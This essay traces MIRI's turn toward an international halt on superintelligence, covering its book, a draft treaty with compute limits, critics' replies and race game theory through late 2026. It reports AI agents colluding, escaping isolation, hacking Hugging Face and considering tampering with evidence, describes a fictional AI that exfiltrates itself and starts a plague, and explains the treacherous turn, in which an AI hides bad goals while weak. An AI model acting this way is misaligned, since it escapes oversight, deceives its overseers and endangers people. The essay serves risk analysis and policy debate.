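In June 2024 MIRI announced that it was parting ways with its agent foundations researchers (MIRI, 2024). One surprised reader pointed out that a pause is useful only if somebody uses the extra time, and asked why MIRI would stop supporting research on the problems people would need to solve. Yudkowsky and Soares had given a partial answer in January. They thought people should not attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make some humans smarter. Wei Dai had given MIRI much the same advice twenty years earlier. Bourgon added that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, so MIRI was asking for a delay, though possibly a very long one.

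*MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* gives the plainest statement of MIRI's new goal, which was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide before it was too late. Advisers had told its staff to soften the message. MIRI replied that it was asking for drastic measures, and that only "the full unvarnished message" would persuade people to take them.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

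Yudkowsky and Soares took this message to the public in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to MIRI (2025), the book became a New York Times bestseller, and millions of people watched interviews with one or both of them. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Companies grow AIs instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the AI performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers what it will do in a new situation.
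2. Training an AI to succeed at hard tasks makes it act as if it wants things, just as a chess program acts as if it wants to win.
3. What it wants will differ from what its makers intended, and the difference may appear only once the AI has options it never had in training.
4. A superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people depend on, and little use for people.
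5. It would win any conflict with humanity.

They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die.

Most of this was more than twenty years old, but the account of where bad goals come from had changed. In 2003 Yudkowsky had pictured programmers who write down a goal and get it wrong, whereas in the book nobody writes the goal down. Scott Alexander's *Book review* retells the example of Mink, a chatbot whose makers train it to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink puts people in cages and makes them chat all day. In another, it likes artificial chat partners better and kills the real ones. In a third, certain strings of nonsense excite it more than any conversation, so it spends eternity having other AIs send it nonsense. All three versions could behave identically while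 they were weak, because pleasing customers would be the best way for each to get what it wanted.

### What MIRI kept and what it dropped

MIRI still thinks that the first superintelligence will probably decide humanity's future, but it no longer believes that a careful team could make that AI safe in time. In the formula for the race to build Friendly AI, a careful team raises the chance of a good outcome by *p*(*q* − *r*), where *p* is its chance of winning, *q* the chance that its AI turns out well, and *r* the chance that a rival's does. MIRI once thought *q* could be much higher than *r*. If both are close to zero, so is the product, even for a team that is certain to win. It then matters little who comes first, which is why the word "anyone" is in the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

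MIRI also kept the purpose of a pivotal act, which was to end the period of acute danger, but it now proposed to do this with a treaty instead of a limited AI. This is a large change for Yudkowsky, who in 2008 had preferred a local project to any plan that needed the support of most governments.

That earlier judgement rested partly on his expectation that builders of advanced AI would manage with ordinary computers, which nobody could control. Instead, the leading systems have needed enormous numbers of specialized chips. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the chips. Governments can find and count these machines and chips, at least for now.

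### The proposed agreement

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft of an international agreement, to show that a halt was technically possible. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs. The draft bans any run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, and puts runs above 10²² under supervision. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and open it to monitoring. Sixteen of these chips, running at a realistic 40% of full speed, do about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. They would need roughly five years to reach 10²⁴, so somebody with a small hidden cluster would find it hard to break the main limit.

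A limit on computing alone would weaken every year as training methods improved. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, then after three years a legal training run would achieve as much as one 27 times larger does today. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is the most intrusive part of the proposal and the hardest to enforce, since a researcher with a good idea may need only a whiteboard and a few chips. Delaying the agreement would make the ban even harder to enforce, because existing AIs would remain in use and are increasingly able to do such research themselves.

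The same team compared four ways the world might respond to the approach of superintelligence. Governments could leave companies mostly alone, the United States could run a national project, countries could threaten to sabotage each other's projects, or they could agree to a halt. According to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), only the halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. This conclusion follows almost directly from MIRI's view that any superintelligence built soon would be fatal. Someone who puts the danger at 10% would also have to weigh the downsides of a halt, including the medical discoveries it would postpone and the power it would give to whoever enforces it.

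### Reviews and replies

Kraus, writing for Lawfare, thought the book left open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what would happen before anyone built one.

Kraus's main hope for alignment was that researchers could use each generation of AI to make the next one safer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that an AI able to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and they add in its online supplement that people cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. The second claim is too strong as stated, because people can check many partial results, such as whether a tool detects a lie that researchers have deliberately trained a model to tell. But they can't check in the same way whether the tool would work on a superintelligence, so the problem of having to succeed on the first critical try remains.

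Kraus also pointed out that intelligence is not the same as power. Much of the book follows a fictional AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a plague. Better security could stop it at each step. By then, Sable might also have to get past billions of other capable AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares answered that these AIs might cooperate with each other and leave people out.

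Something like this happened on a small scale in 2026. According to *Do not accept*, a website that MIRI launched that autumn, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet during a test. They created a message board, and about 700 of them helped hack Hugging Face, which stores AI models for other developers. They ran code on its machines, and one in five showed interest in tampering with the evidence. The attack makes cooperation between AIs much harder to dismiss. But all the agents belonged to one company, so the attack is weaker evidence about whether the AIs of rival companies would side with each other against their owners.

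Finally, Kraus found it implausible that society would fail to notice the danger, as it does in the book. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet its makers hardly test it, governments have no serious rules, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. When AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026, the world was already paying a good deal of attention to AI risk, so Kraus was right on that point. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post for the book's first anniversary, gives a less reassuring account of the same year. Agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May, the company disclosed it only at the end of July, and an outside investigation in August showed that it was much worse than the company had first implied.

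The harshest critics were Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate human work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they complained that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and abstract theory when there are real AIs to examine. They argued that the theory predates language models, and that today's models seem to understand human wishes and mostly try to satisfy them. They doubted that anything could count against the theory if good behaviour never does.

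Yudkowsky and Soares have two answers. The first is that an outcome can be easy to predict even when the path to it is not. Nobody can say where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but anyone can say that the ice will melt. This comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because people have seen ice melt many times and have never seen a superhuman AI. Their better answer is the treacherous turn, the idea that an AI with bad goals would behave well while it was weak, just as an AI with good goals would.

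Suppose, for illustration, that a model with good goals passes a set of tests 95% of the time, a model with bad goals passes 80% of the time, and the two are equally likely at the start. A pass raises the chance of good goals only from 50% to 54%, while a failure raises the chance of bad goals from 50% to 80%. MIRI may therefore reasonably learn more from one rogue agent than from many helpful ones. But each pass is still some evidence of good goals, and a long run of passes on different tests should have made MIRI somewhat less confident. The tests would be worthless only if models always passed them whatever their goals, and the models of 2026 do not hide their misbehaviour nearly that well.

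Alexander takes a position between the two sides. He puts the chance of catastrophe below 25% and supports gradual measures such as making companies more open, though he writes that MIRI sees this as like wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. He also explains why sensible people resist the book without refuting it. They hear of many possible disasters that would change everything if true, and they can't drop everything for each one. Fear of overpopulation, for example, led governments to sterilize millions of people by force, and the predicted disaster never came. Alexander thinks AI deserves more concern than most such warnings, but this is a judgement about how to treat uncertain dangers, which arguments about alignment can't settle.

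### The careful company and the leading country

As MIRI gave up on building superintelligence safely, others were using its old argument for doing so. Dario Amodei, who had questioned Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2013, now runs Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that refusing to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic's middle way was to build AI carefully and succeed commercially, to push its competitors to compete on safety too.

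This resembles MIRI's 2004 plan, with a large company in place of the small team, but it depends less on the first-mover effect. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that with many developers, the risk depends on how carefully each of them trains, inspects and restricts its models. He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. On this view, a careful company can do some good without finishing first. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that care makes little difference if nobody yet knows how to build superhuman AI safely.

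Competition also limits how careful such a company can be. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it dropped the promise, arguing that pausing made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead. In June it said that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. These positions are consistent if a pause helps only when everyone joins it, but they mean that Anthropic keeps racing until everyone agrees to pause.

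Governments hear a similar argument about countries. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) goes further, proposing secure new data centres and an offensive intelligence operation to disrupt adversaries' similar projects. Anthropic has called the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI one of the greatest threats to a successful transition, because automated surveillance would let a dictatorship rule without depending on human enforcers.

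### When racing is a mistake

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman replied to the case for a national race. They start from its supporters' assumptions that superintelligence would give whoever controls it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. If so, a country about to lose the race has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the leader first. The leader has a strong reason to skip precautions, and may lose control of its AI. If it keeps control, a few people in its government will hold power that no court or election can check. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the assumptions that make winning attractive are also reasons not to race.

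They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing regardless of what the other does. An invented example shows how the two differ. Suppose winning with an AI under control is worth 10 to a country, losing to a rival that controls its AI is worth −10, and an AI nobody controls is worth −20 to both. If neither races, each gets 0. A country racing alone has a 50% chance of keeping control. If both race, haste cuts that chance to 40%, and each is equally likely to win. The table gives the average result for the first country.

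| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −15 |
| Race | −5 | −12 |

The country does best by doing what its rival does. If both hold back, it gets 0 rather than the −5 it would get by racing, and if both race, it gets −12 rather than the −15 it would get by holding back. It should therefore hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 37.5%. If the chance of keeping control rises to 80% when one country races and 70% when both do, racing is worth 4 if the rival holds back and −6 if the rival races. Each country then does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up at −6, although they would get 0 if both held back.

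With these values, racing against a restrained rival is the better choice only if the chance of keeping control is above two-thirds. Much of the disagreement between MIRI and the advocates of a national project is therefore about how hard alignment is. *The Manhattan Trap* is convincing if control is doubtful. It is less convincing to a government whose advisers say its own engineers will keep control, and governments will be able to find such advisers.

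The example also shows why trust matters even to governments that accept the danger. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a mathematical model of competing firms with a similar result. When trust is low, every equilibrium (where no firm gains by changing course alone) ends in disaster. When trust is intermediate, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. When it is high, rational firms become very unlikely to race forever. Inspections could therefore change whether a country or company wants to race, as well as catch cheating. This is a good reason to develop ways of verifying an agreement before anyone is ready to sign one, as MIRI's governance team has been doing.

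### From the 2025 statement to December 2026

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the political strategist Steve Bannon. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support for it. This puts the burden of proof on the builders, as Yudkowsky's rule of 2002 did. The statement does not specify how anyone would enforce the ban, whereas MIRI's draft agreement does.

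The idea of slowing down reached the AI companies the following autumn. On 9 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the danger of human extinction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, report that public attention surged and that the heads of leading AI companies then called for a slowdown. In his first essay, published within days, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, and that developers must slow it down so that work on the risks could keep up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but doubts that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, least of all under the guidance of a company that was winning the race and preparing to go public.

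Yoshua Bengio drew a different lesson about careful companies in "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (October 2026), which urged their safety-minded staff to resign. Such an employee may raise *q*, the chance in the earlier formula that the company's AI turns out well, but may also help the company move faster and make its work look responsible. If many such people leave, the remaining staff may take more risks. The advice best suits employees whose managers ignore their warnings.

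By December Amodei was asking for laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's five proposed principles, including outside testing, evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The speed limit would restrict the process by which Yudkowsky had once planned to build a seed AI. Mowshowitz was frustrated that Amodei still asserted, without much argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

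MIRI wants progress towards superintelligence to halt, not just slow down. Its staff now publish daily news and commentary on AI, including on jobs and privacy, to reach people who do not already worry about extinction. They also collect statements by Chinese officials in favour of international cooperation. These statements are weak evidence of what China would accept, but AI is at least being discussed at the right level. It came up at the United Nations and during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, according to *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

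The *Do not accept* campaign presents superintelligence as a set of terms and conditions that companies have accepted on everyone's behalf. In *rcc's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user complained that the campaign's film never defines superintelligence or explains why it would kill anyone, so it mostly persuades viewers that extinction is bad. The complaint is reasonable, though a short film may do enough if it leads people to look for the argument. Soares has not become more hopeful about how much time is left. In October he said that humanity more likely than not has less than ten years, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026).

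On 30 November, the UK Prime Minister's Office announced the most ambitious plan from a head of government in "We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI" (November 2026). Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact", in which countries would agree that humans must always keep control of AI. It would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is close to the threshold Yudkowsky described in 2000. Unlike MIRI's draft, which would make countries and companies stop building more powerful AI, the compact would set conditions for those that continue.
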